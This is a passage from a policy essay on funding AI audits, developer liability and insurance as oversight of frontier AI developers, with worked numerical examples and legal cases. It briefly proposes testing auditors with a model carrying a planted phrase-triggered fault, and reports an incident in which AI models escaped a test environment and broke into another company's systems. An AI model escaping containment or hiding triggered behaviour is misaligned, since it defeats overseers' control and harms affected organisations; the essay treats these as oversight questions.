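| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auditee-pays | The developer | The developer | The auditor wants repeat business |
| Pooled fund | Developers, by law | An independent administrator | The administrator may not recognize good work |
| Levy for supervision only | Companies, by law | The audited company | The auditor still wants repeat business |
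| Ordered review | The reviewed firm | The regulator or the firm | It happens only when the regulator asks |
| Payment by users | Customers | Customers | Others can use the results for free |

A voluntary fund would be quicker to set up but easier to abandon. Meta created a trust with $130 million over six years for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about what people can post. The trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and separate trustees must agree before it ends one. But Kalkar and colleagues note that the board relies entirely on Meta to keep adding money. An AI evaluator funded this way might judge each case independently but still worry about whether the company would keep paying.

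If users pay for the audit, the developer no longer has influence over the fees, but free-riding returns because each business would prefer to read a report that others had paid for. The publisher could restrict the report to subscribers, but then no one else would learn what it found.

Users can have conflicts of interest too. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that investors' positions were likely to bias the ratings they paid for. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. A bank that has built its customer service around one AI model might likewise prefer not to pay for bad news about it. Users would probably also fund few tests for dangers to other people. Insurers, who could also pay for audits, have a more direct stake in their accuracy.

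Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, argues that a rating agency won't become accurate just because nobody pays it to be inaccurate. He thinks revenue from investors might help. For AI audits, a pooled fund is more likely to pay for work that protects outsiders, but it would need something like Gujarat's repeat visits to give auditors a reason to be accurate.

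### Few developers, few auditors and no agreed measurement

When there are few developers, losing one as a client hurts an auditor more. In the audit firm example, which assumed five clients, honest work was more profitable if the chance of getting caught was above 14%. With 100 clients, the threshold would be only 0.7%, because getting caught would put far more business at risk than one honest report would. With two clients, it would be 35%. If someone other than the developers assigned the auditors, an unfavorable report would no longer risk losing a client, and the threshold with two clients would fall to 15%. A 20% chance that a repeat test would expose dishonest work would then be enough to make honesty more profitable, but it wouldn't be enough if developers chose their auditors.

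A nonprofit evaluator such as METR has no fees from developers to lose, but it could lose the access it needs to do its work and attract donors. METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's evidence, so the need for access doesn't prevent all criticism, but outsiders can't tell how often it softens a report. A legal right of access would do more to protect the independence of an evaluator like METR than changing how it is paid.

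Having few auditors partly offsets the danger of shopping, since a developer that dislikes one has few others to try. Duflo and colleagues also expect auditors in a concentrated market to care more about their reputations, but they note that recent American history suggests this isn't enough without regulation. One reason, according to *Intermediaries Revisited*, is that certifiers that rivals can't easily displace invest in accuracy to protect their profits, but can also save money by letting accuracy slip from time to time. A regulator that forced their profits down might remove their reason to invest in accuracy at all.

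The shortage of AI auditors makes repeat testing harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and the engineering colleges that checked their work weren't competitors. In AI, the second auditor might be a rival that wants to discredit the first, or a friend that is lenient and expects leniency in return. Kalkar and colleagues point out that evaluators and developers' employees often know each other and think about risk in similar ways. Two such evaluators could make the same mistake even if neither was trying to please anyone. Government institutes could do some of the repeat tests, since they don't compete for fees, and specialists from other fields might notice different problems.

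The largest difference is that Gujarat's auditors measured things like sulfur dioxide concentration, which has a standard measurement procedure and a legal limit. Suppose an AI model gives dangerous help on average once in 500 attempts, and two evaluators each make 500 attempts. Each has a 37% chance of seeing no dangerous help, so two equally honest and competent evaluators would disagree nearly half the time. A scheme that cut the first evaluator's pay whenever the second found something the first had missed would often penalize the first for bad luck.

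Paying auditors for accuracy is therefore practical only for the parts of an AI audit whose answers can be checked, such as whether a developer's monitor recorded every session in a sample. For the other parts, a reviewer could check whether the first evaluator made the attempts it reported and followed up on the suspicious ones. Kalkar and colleagues want a standards body to separate the criteria that evaluators can already measure reliably from those they can't, and they would require auditors to disclose when no reliable method exists.

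A government institute or licensing agency could test auditors by giving them a model with a planted fault, without telling them it is a test. Because the tester knows the fault, it can check whether they find it. An institute could, for example, train a model to give dangerous help only when a request contains a certain phrase. An auditor that missed this fault might still be good at finding faults that nobody planted, so the institute would need to plant many different kinds before using the results to decide which auditors get more work.

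## Whether legal liability makes developers buy more oversight

Legal liability can give a developer a reason to want an audit that mostly protects other people. If the developer has to pay for the harm its models cause, an audit that prevents that harm saves it money. Better ways of choosing and paying auditors can lead them to report more honestly, but they don't give the developer this reason to want an audit.

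In the original audit example, each unit of effort costs 1, and q units are worth 4√q to the developer and 16√q to everyone else. Let s be the share of outsiders' losses that the developer expects to pay. It then values the audit at (4 + 16s)√q and buys

q = (2 + 8s)²

With no liability, the developer buys 4 units of oversight. If it bears all the outside harm, it buys 100, the efficient level. If its assets cover only a quarter of the harm, it buys 16. Victims also have to sue and win, and if they succeed only half the time, the developer's expected share of the harm, s, falls from 25% to 12.5% and it buys 9.

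A subsidy could also produce 100 units, but the government would have to know in advance how much outsiders benefit. With liability, a court can measure the harm after it happens.

### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes no matter how careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires.

Strict liability gives a solvent developer a reason to buy any test that prevents more harm than it costs, including tests no court would think to require. Negligence creates demand only for the checks a court is likely to expect. If courts treated 36 units of audit effort as reasonable, the developer in the example would buy exactly 36.

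Negligence can do better than strict liability when the developer can't pay in full. Suppose outsiders' expected losses are 400 without an audit, courts require 100 units, and the developer's assets cover a quarter of the harm. Under strict liability, the developer buys 16 units and expects to pay 84 in damages. Under negligence, buying another 84 units would free it from those damages and bring it 24 in other benefits, so it buys all 100. It would do the same as long as its assets covered at least 18% of the harm. Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that, more generally, as a company's assets shrink, strict liability stops producing enough care sooner than negligence does.

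This advantage of negligence depends on courts knowing how much testing is enough, and AI has no settled standard. Negligence also leaves some harm uncompensated. After 100 units of auditing, outsiders still expect to lose 240, and a developer that has met the standard can ignore that loss when deciding whether to release the model.

### Developers that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it may cause. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, lists this among several distortions that weaken a company's incentive to take care. Another is the prospect of a government bailout, which also limits what the company can lose. Trout argues that market forces supplement liability fairly well for small risks and for accidents that hurt a company's own customers, but do too little to make companies guard against catastrophes that hurt outsiders.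 He works for the AI Underwriting Company, which would gain if more developers bought insurance.

Whether a large developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported a profit of about $132 billion for 2025 and ended the year with about $127 billion in cash and securities. It could pay $10 billion in damages for a fraud, but not $1 trillion for a pandemic.

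Market value is a poor guide to what a company can pay. It reflects the future profits investors expect, which a disaster could eliminate. The company could try to sell new shares, but few people would buy them if the money went straight to victims. Limited liability usually protects shareholders' other wealth, and lenders may have the first claim on data centers and chips. If a developer worth $1 trillion could raise only $50 billion after causing $1 trillion of harm, s would be 5% and the developer would buy about 6 units of audit effort, hardly more than with no liability.

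The formula assumes that audits make a disaster less likely. Some checks, such as a test of how quickly a developer can shut down a misbehaving model, only limit the damage. If that test cut the harm from $1 trillion to $500 billion, a developer with $50 billion would lose everything either way. A judgment-proof developer therefore has even less reason to pay for limiting a disaster than for preventing one.

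In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compared liability with safety rules on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay, whether it is likely to escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. Liability looks well suited to everyday AI errors, because developers usually know more than regulators and lawsuits cost money only when something goes wrong. For catastrophes, there are strong reasons to have rules, even though developers still know more. A developer may be unable to pay, victims may never trace a pandemic to a model, and a court may blame the criminal who misused the model. Shavell concluded that it often makes sense to use liability and regulation together.

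### Audits as evidence for plaintiffs

Liability can also discourage audits, because a report of a fault is useful to anyone who sues over it.

Suppose an audit would find two faults, only one of which the developer can fix before release. Each has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm. Without an audit, victims have a 20% chance of proving negligence, so the developer expects to pay $4 million. With an audit, the developer fixes the first fault, but the report shows that it knew about the second. That raises the victims' chance to 80%, so the developer expects to pay $8 million. The audit halves the expected harm but doubles the damages the developer expects to pay. The developer could delay the release until it fixed both faults, but a rival that skipped the audit wouldn't have to delay.

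This problem arises mainly under negligence. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness. If they always won, the same audit would cut expected damages from $20 million to $10 million. Courts could also solve the problem by treating a failure to look as careless. If victims had an 80% chance of winning against a developer that hadn't looked, the audit would save the developer $8 million.

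Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, describe the same difficulty with pollution. The law has to give a company reasons both to look for violations and to comply, and they found that conventional remedies don't do this adequately. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) recounts several well-known cases in which companies, including the brewer Coors in Colorado, discovered that practices they had thought harmless were breaking pollution rules. They told the regulators, who might never have noticed, and received large fines.

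An AI developer can already try to keep an audit out of court by having its lawyers commission it, since attorney-client privilege may then apply. That could make the developer more willing to look for problems, but it would have to keep the report confidential to keep the privilege. Liability can therefore reduce disclosure even when it doesn't reduce testing.

### Laws that protected environmental audits

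After the Coors case, American states began to protect companies that audited themselves. Privilege laws kept audit documents out of court, and immunity laws waived penalties for violations that a company found and reported. More than 20 states had passed such laws by the late 1990s, so researchers can check whether they led to more auditing.

The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed environmental managers at 988 factories in more than 30 states. The results below are from Stoner and Miller (1999), *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*.

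| Protection in the state | Audited four years earlier | Audited at the time of the survey | Auditing factories that had disclosed a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privilege or immunity law | 74% | 78% | 28% |
| Audit policy, but no law | 76% | 82% | 29% |
| Neither | 73% | 80% | 29% |

The differences in auditing rates were too small to distinguish from chance. Among managers who knew that their state had an audit law, 62% said it had made no difference to their audits. But 90% of factories said that finding and correcting violations before an inspector did was a very important reason for auditing. In 1996 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote to 22 small steel mills, offering lower penalties for violations they disclosed and announcing that it would inspect such mills the next year. Twelve disclosed violations. The agency didn't compare the 22 mills with mills that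 got no letter, so the result is only suggestive.

Stoner and Miller worked for the EPA, which opposed the privilege laws and funded the survey but didn't write its questions. Only 41% of the factories contacted took part. The survey recorded whether factories audited, so it doesn't show whether the laws led to more thorough audits.

*Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) looked at pollution instead, using toxic emissions from 93 industries across the 50 states between 1989 and 2003. Privilege laws were associated with 15.7% lower emissions, and complete immunity with 11.7% higher emissions, after allowing for lasting differences between industries and states and for nationwide changes over time. When the analysis also accounted for the previous year's emissions, the differences shrank to 8.1% lower and 4.5% higher. The published version, *Self-Policing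 Statutes* (2013), also finds that privilege tends to reduce pollution.

Their explanation is that both protections encourage companies to look for violations but weaken their incentive to prevent them. Privilege leaves most of the penalty in place, so the extra searching has the larger effect. Complete immunity removes the penalty, so companies take less care. Partial penalty reductions for small businesses were also associated with lower emissions.

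These estimates are uncertain, partly because a few states could account for the difference between them. Of the 22 states with immunity laws, 20 also had privilege laws, and only four states had privilege laws alone. In a state with both, the two effects nearly cancel out. Guerrero and Innes also had no data on audits, so the increase in auditing is an inference. Still, the survey provides no evidence that legal protection makes many more companies start auditing, and the emissions data are a reason to be wary of complete immunity.

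### Full immunity, a presumption or nothing

Under an early draft of California's SB 813, certification was a complete defense to injury and property claims unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes a company that notices serious problems in certified self-driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't sue the company or the developer. The committee's staff also thought businesses would avoid examining the certified systems they used, so that nobody could show they had meant to cause harm.

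Under the bill's next draft, victims could overcome the presumption of reasonable care with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The presumption did not cover businesses that used the certified systems.

Connecticut's pilot program, which starts in October 2027, offers less. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), a developer can show a court that its model passed verification, but only in a private lawsuit over injury or property damage, and only if the verification covered that specific harm. It can't use the result to defend against state enforcement. It also loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. The last condition matters most here because it gives developers a reason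 to act on an audit as well as buy one.

Protection from liability can lead a developer to audit more but take less care in other ways. Suppose a developer chooses how much effort to put into auditing and into another kind of care that the auditor can't see, such as monitoring the model after release. Each has the same costs and benefits as audit effort in the original example. Outsiders expect to lose 400 if the developer does neither. Without protection, the developer expects to pay a quarter of their losses. A certificate requires 36 units of auditing and either halves the share the developer expects to pay, as a presumption might, or removes liability completely.

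| Protection | Audit effort | Other care | Outsiders' expected losses | Net gain to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16 | 16 | 272 | 128 |
| Presumption of care | 36 | 9 | 256 | 135 |
| Full immunity | 36 | 4 | 272 | 120 |

Full immunity more than doubles the auditing but leaves outsiders exactly as badly off as no protection, because the developer cuts back on everything the auditor can't see. The presumption works best because it encourages the developer to get audited while leaving it more reason to be careful than full immunity does.

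A stricter certificate changes the ranking. If the certificate required 100 units, the developer would accept it in return for full immunity, and the net gain would be 136. The developer wouldn't accept it in return for the presumption, because the audit would cost more than the protection was worth. Full immunity is therefore easiest to defend when the certificate is very demanding. But the Judiciary Committee's staff warned that certifiers competing for business would lower their standards, and Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

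Immunity also does more damage when liability is already effective. Without immunity, a developer that could pay for all the harm would choose 100 units of both auditing and care, for a net gain of 200. Immunity with the easier certificate would reduce that gain to 120. For catastrophes that no developer could pay for, liability creates less incentive, so immunity removes less, although victims would still lose any compensation they might have received.

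Shavell made the related argument in 1984 that if following a safety rule protected companies from lawsuits, none would do more than the rule required, even though some should because their activities are unusually dangerous. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members earn money from lawsuits, opposed SB 813. They argued that no special protection was needed because a developer can already tell a court that it followed a good standard, and the court can decide how much that should count.

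### Suing the auditor

Making auditors liable for what they miss gives them a reason to be thorough. Suppose a superficial audit would save an auditor $300,000 but raise its chance of missing a disastrous fault by 2 percentage points. The auditor will do careful work if missing the fault would cost it more than $15 million.

A limit of $20 million on damages would therefore be enough. A careful auditor might still have a 0.5% chance of missing the fault, so it would pay $100,000 in damages on average, which it could add to its fee. If there were no limit and the fault caused $1 billion of harm, the average cost would be $5 million, ten times the fee. Few developers would pay that much, so the auditor would probably turn down the job.

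Unlimited liability could drive out well-funded auditors and leave the market to those with too little money to pay damages. An auditor with only $100,000 could still take the job because it would have little to lose. Auditors who stayed might also stick to narrow questions and standard checklists that are easy to defend in court.

Accountants have the same problem. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to make accountants liable for simple negligence to a lender who wasn't their client, partly because one mistake could expose them to enormous claims from people they had never dealt with. In 2008 the European Commission recommended that governments limit the liability of those who audit listed companies, because very few firms could do the largest audits. AI evaluation has even fewer qualified firms, and one large lawsuit could use up all of METR's $71 million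 in commitments. A limit that didn't apply to deliberate or reckless misconduct would keep most of the incentive without scaring away careful auditors. The limit would also have to be an amount auditors could pay.

### The law in the United States and Europe

The United States has no general federal law on liability for harm from AI, so victims rely mostly on state negligence and product liability law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her teenage son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead and treated the app as a product for some of them. The ruling came early in the case, so it didn't decide whether the company was liable.

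In AB 316, the California Legislature (2025) barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't introduce strict liability, and companies can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault. SB 813, as enacted, makes certain audits relevant evidence but creates no presumption for either side.

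Connecticut also gives employers a reason to test hiring software for bias. Courts may treat such tests as a mitigating factor in discrimination cases and consider their quality, scope, recency and results, according to DCI Consulting's *Connecticut's New AI Law*. This rewards thorough tests more than token ones. Under a separate program, businesses that use AI can apply for a presumption that they comply with consumer protection and privacy laws and for a period of at least ten days to fix a problem before the state acts, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

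The European Union is moving toward strict liability. A new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and lets people claim for injury, damage to their property and loss of personal data files without proving carelessness. It applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that an AI company was at fault.

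Under the directive, a court can also order a company to hand over evidence, and can presume that a product is defective if the company refuses. It can make the same presumption when a defect seems likely but the technology is too complex for the victim to prove it. A developer that avoids audits to leave no records may therefore benefit less in Europe than in an American negligence case. But the directive doesn't require developers to carry insurance or set money aside, so one that can't afford to pay for a catastrophe still has too little reason to prevent it.

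## Whether insurers would supply the missing oversight

Governments could require developers to insure against harm that they can't afford to pay for. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a developer's risk, so it should want an accurate audit. An auditor that the developer hires has a reason to be lenient, because it may lose the client if its report is unfavorable.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in AI Frontiers that insurers would make better verifiers than auditors paid by developers. Fire insurers backed the testing laboratory that became UL in 1894, when electricity was new and they had to pay for the fires it caused. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates the safety of cars. Under Weil's plan, the government would set the minimum insurance that developers must carry and check that insurers were solvent, but insurers would judge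 the risks. They could hire outside evaluators, who would work for a client that loses money if the evaluation is wrong.

Suppose an insurer has promised to pay up to $100 million for harm that a developer causes. If a $500,000 inspection leads the developer to fix a fault, and this lowers the chance of a full claim from 3% to 2%, the insurer saves an average of $1 million in claims. The insurer needn't care whether the developer likes the report, unless the developer can switch to a more lenient rival.

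### Premiums, conditions and inspections

Insurers have several ways to make their customers safer, according to Trout. They can charge risky customers more. In an American study he cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in the hope of a discount became 30% safer. Insurers can also refuse to cover companies that don't take certain precautions, and they can inspect customers while a policy is running. Deductibles and co-payments leave the customer with part of each loss. Some insurers also pay for safety research, and car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did.

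These tools have to make up for a problem that insurance itself creates. Moral hazard is the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. In the earlier audit example, a developer whose assets cover a quarter of the harm to outsiders buys 16 units of audit effort. Suppose it now has insurance for all of that harm, and let m be the share of the reduction in expected claims that the insurer passes on through a lower premium. The developer buys

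q = (2 + 8m)²

If the premium is the same however much auditing the developer does, then m, the share of the reduction in risk that the premium reflects, is zero. The developer then buys only 4 units of auditing, fewer than it would without insurance. If the premium fully reflects the lower risk, the developer buys 100 units, the efficient level. Insurance leads to more auditing only if m is above 25%, the share of the harm that the developer would pay for without insurance.

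A co-payment helps a little. If the premium is flat and the developer pays 10% of every loss, the developer buys about 8 units instead of 4. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, whose 2022 article *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* is a leading skeptical account, say that co-payments and deductibles are really an absence of insurance. The co-payment works that way here, since the developer is uninsured for its 10% share, but Trout replies that even a small co-payment can change behavior a lot.

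### Trout's two-step test

Trout judges whether insurance would reduce harm by first asking what already weakens a company's incentive to take care. In the example, a developer that could pay for all the harm would buy 100 units of auditing without insurance, so insurance could reduce its auditing but not increase it. A developer that could pay for only 5% of the harm would buy about 6 units, and insurance would increase that if m was above 5%. Insurance could therefore help most with harms that a developer can't pay for.

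Trout also points to the race for market share, free-riding on safety research and the industry's shared reputation. He adds that the fastest developer may be the one that most underestimates the danger. An insurer that covered all the leading developers wouldn't care which one won. Because it would pay all their claims, it would have more reason than any single developer to fund a shared test.

Second, Trout asks whether insurers would do enough to overcome moral hazard. Insurers put more effort into a few large policies than into many small ones, and people in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Insurers that specialize in one industry tend to do better, and so do mutuals, which their customers own.

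Abraham and Schwarcz point out that when an insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival that didn't pay can offer that customer a lower premium. Competing insurers may therefore under-supply inspections for the same reason that competing developers under-supply research.

Evidence from pollution insurance gives Trout's test some support. In the studies he reviews, insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance against disasters, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, appears to have made them more careful. He doesn't estimate how large the effect would be for AI.

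Trout, who wrote *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), works for the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. He states in the paper that he finished the research before joining the company and that it didn't fund the work.

### What cyber insurers did

Cyber insurance is the most obvious precedent, and it is mostly discouraging. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied its implications for AI in 2025 and concluded that insurers had competed on price and breadth of coverage instead of making customers more secure, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Insurers' security requirements were shallow and inconsistently enforced. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped finance later attacks.

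Some insurers even made it harder to learn from attacks. After a breach, they provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. An insurer pays for its customer's liability, which can differ from the harm done. If hiding a fault costs less than fixing it, the insurer may prefer to hide it. Trout accepts this criticism and wants transparency rules and strict liability, which would leave insurers less to gain from legal maneuvers.

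Cyber insurance has nevertheless been profitable. In 2017, the year of the huge WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of what they collected in premiums. Trout takes such figures as evidence that insurers can price a new risk fairly well overall. They can do this using a company's size and industry, without knowing how careful it is.

Trout thinks crude pricing would still be useful for AI, because a developer that deployed its models more widely would pay more. Such pricing would give the developer a reason to slow down but no reason to buy an audit. In the example, m would still be zero and the developer would buy 4 units. To get more auditing, the insurer would have to lower the premium for developers that buy it or make it a condition of coverage.

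According to Trout, cyber insurers have recently begun scanning customers' systems continuously, and they now agree on requiring certain precautions, such as logins that need more than a password. These changes came decades after the first cyber policies. Scanning for known weaknesses is also much easier to automate than searching for dangerous behavior in a new AI model.

### Who gains from an insurer's audit

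An insurer can also lose money by auditing. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models a professional firm, such as a radiology group, that uses AI to write its reports. Clients can't tell from a polished report whether the firm still has staff who could catch the AI's mistakes. The firm can reassure them by promising to pay damages if a mistake gets through, which costs less if its staff are skilled. An insurer covers part of those damages and can audit the firm to learn how skilled its staff are.

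In Bauer's illustrative numbers, the AI fails on 25% of jobs. Skilled staff catch 84% of the failures and unskilled staff catch 17%. Clients can prove 60% of the failures that nobody catches. On a job with $1 million of coverage, the insurer therefore expects to pay about $24,000 if the staff are skilled.

| | No audit | Fully accurate audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Premium for a skilled firm | $93,000 | $30,000 |
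| Expected claims | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Insurer's profit before the cost of the audit | $68,000 | $6,000 |

Without an audit, the insurer bases its premium on the average firm in the profession. But only skilled firms find the promise worth making, so the insurer profits by charging them for the mistakes of unskilled firms that never become its customers, and an audit would end that profit. If the insurer based its premium only on the firms it covered, it would already charge $30,000, and an audit would only add to its costs.

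Proposition 4 of the paper shows that an insurer acting alone won't audit at all, however cheap the audit is. But the insurer and the firm together would gain from some auditing, because it makes the promise convincing on more jobs. Clients would also gain, since they could identify skilled firms on those jobs, but the insurer gets none of that benefit. In Bauer's numbers, the best audit for the insurer and the firm together would have a 6.5% chance of revealing the staff's skill, and the best audit for everyone would have an 8% chance. Selling more insurance without auditing doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't widen the range of jobs on which any one promise separates skilled firms from unskilled ones.

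The shortage is small in these numbers, which Bauer chose for illustration. His model is also narrow. It has two types of firm and one standard promise, it leaves out catastrophes, and only clients are harmed. The staff's skill is fixed before the audit, so the audit can't prevent mistakes. An AI developer's insurer would have a reason to inspect that Bauer's insurer lacks, because an inspection that got a fault fixed would reduce claims without changing the premium already agreed.

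The model is more relevant to businesses that use AI, since customers often can't judge how well these businesses supervise it. Bauer, who works for Aegis Compliance and Strategies, recommends disclosure or documentation standards for insurers' audits. A skilled firm could then pay for a good audit itself instead of hoping its insurer will do one.

### AI insurance now on sale

Many business insurance policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI, because insurers wrote them before companies used it widely. A July 2026 report from AIUC, written with researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organizations, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from such "silent" coverage. Because insurers haven't priced that risk, businesses that are careful with AI don't pay lower premiums.

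Insurers are now trying to exclude AI from ordinary policies. More than 60 insurance groups have filed for exclusions, and American state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests, according to CSIS. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its coverage just because a plaintiff mentioned AI in a lawsuit. But insurers don't always use the exclusions that regulators approve. AIG has permission for one and says it has no current plans to apply it.

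The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, published a chart of 14 AI risks and eight types of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, 90 were excluded, nine had limited coverage and 13 were covered. The chart makes the gap look larger than it is, because a company usually needs only one policy to cover a given risk. For example, product liability insurance may cover an injury from faulty AI even if the other seven types of policy don't.

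A small market in AI insurance has grown up alongside the exclusions:

| Seller | What it covers | Most it will pay | Check on the customer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIUC | AI agents | $50 million | Certification, with outside tests every quarter |
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false outputs and breaches of regulation | $25 million | Not reported |
| Munich Re | AI that performs worse than agreed | Not reported | An agreed measure of performance |

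Other insurers ask for less evidence. Beazley's underwriters ask customers structured questions about how they govern AI. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Munich Re's HSB division sells small and medium businesses a policy that covers accidents such as water damage after a chatbot gives bad installation instructions. AXA XL covers companies that build or deploy their own generative models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT.

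AIUC's policy shows that insurance can pay for repeated outside tests. But it mostly pays for tests of products that could hurt the customer's own business, and customers already have a reason to buy such tests. The largest gap in oversight is at the developers of the most advanced models, who have little insurance. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of coverage for new AI risks, far less than the claims against it. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

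CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that many businesses are effectively barred from activities they can't insure. The leading AI developers, however, have kept growing with very little insurance. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey also think the concern is exaggerated. They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. Fathom funded the CSIS report, which recommends licensing independent verification organizations.

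Exclusions could strengthen or weaken oversight. A business that loses silent coverage must bear its own losses, so it may test its AI more carefully. If it can't afford those losses, it may do nothing, and anyone it harms may go uncompensated. Insurers that can judge the risk are the most likely to bring back coverage with strict conditions, but even specialists struggle to judge it for the most capable models. The broker Gallagher Re found that insurers can't properly evaluate these models, because developers restrict access to some of them and public benchmarks have become too easy.

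### Nuclear insurance and the narrow mandate

The nuclear industry is the best example of insurers providing serious oversight. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and adjusts each plant's premium according to what it finds. Serious safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than 90 percent, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. Their contribution is hard to isolate because a federal agency regulates the same plants.

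Insurers were also better than the government at estimating the danger. In the 1970s, they expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report put it at once in 20,000. For a country with 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate implies an incident every four years, and the government's implies one every 200 years. The insurers' figure turned out to be roughly right, even though they had very little data.

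Private insurers wouldn't cover nuclear plants until Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which committed the government to covering the largest losses. They also had only a small number of plants to insure, all in known places. By contrast, CSIS points out that one fault in a widely used AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. But if insurers covered AI developers instead of their customers, they would again have only a few companies to inspect.

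Trout therefore wants a narrow mandate. Only the developers of the most advanced models would have to buy insurance, and only for specified catastrophes, but they would need at least about $2 billion of coverage. Insurers couldn't exclude biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. He compares this with a broad mandate that would make many companies buy about $100 million of coverage for all sorts of AI harm. In that case, he expects insurers to exclude catastrophes if they can, spend little on inspections and wait to learn about the risk from claims.

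Inspections are worth more to an insurer when the policy is larger. Lowering the chance of a full claim by one percentage point saves an insurer $1 million on a $100 million policy but $20 million on a $2 billion one. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of coverage. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. If the insurer spent 5% of that on inspections, each developer's inspections would get $10 million a year, as much as the American government's testing center gets for all its work.

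Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies much larger than $500 million. He would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and if they didn't, the government could make insurers set up a joint company to cover them. He would not let a developer meet the insurance requirement through a captive, an insurer that the developer owns. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which would leave the risk with the developer and give no outsider a reason to inspect the developer.

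A mutual owned by AI developers would return any surplus to them, so they would all gain from cheap ways to prevent claims. It could also borrow their engineers, who know more about AI than insurance staff do. As the only insurer in the market, it would have no rivals to take advantage of its safety research. But the developers would own their overseer, and they might all prefer it to be lenient. Trout notes that courts often judge negligence by an industry's usual practice, which gives a monopoly insurer a reason to keep that practice undemanding. This is another reason he favors strict liability.

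### Catastrophes larger than any policy

Even a $2 billion policy is small compared with the worst harms. Lowering the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one in a million is worth $1 million to society. It is worth only $2,000 to an insurer that would pay at most $2 billion, and $50 to one that would pay at most $50 million. Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect such extreme risks. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and keep public oversight of the risks they don't price.

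Weil also argues that precautions against ordinary claims can prevent catastrophes. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. To avoid paying for a similar incident, an insurer would want stronger containment, which would also help against a much more dangerous model. Other checks, such as testing whether a model can help design a virus, do little to prevent ordinary claims, so an insurer would have little reason to pay for them.

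Developers could share the cost of larger harms. A proposal published by the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) would make each developer pay part of any damages another couldn't cover, giving them all a reason to watch one another. In the audit example, four rivals might split the 75% of the harm that the fifth developer can't pay for. Each would value q units of auditing the fifth at 3√q. Since the fifth already buys 16 units, no rival would buy an extra unit on its own, because it would recover only 37.5% of the cost. If all five acted together, they would choose 100 units. The proposal therefore works best if developers form a mutual or some other joint body.

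AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could instead require catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer, but would lose their money if a defined AI catastrophe occurred. Because the fund would already hold the money, it couldn't fail to pay in the way an insurer might. But an investor with a small share of many bonds would have less reason than a specialized insurer to inspect a developer.

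All forms of liability insurance depend on what the developer is liable for. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, told California's advisers that insurance probably wouldn't work without liability. If a court held only the criminal who misused a model liable, the developer would owe nothing, so its insurer would have no claim to pay and no financial reason to test for that misuse. A law that protected certified developers from lawsuits would also remove their insurers' financial reason to test.

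## Whether mandates and government purchasing produce real oversight

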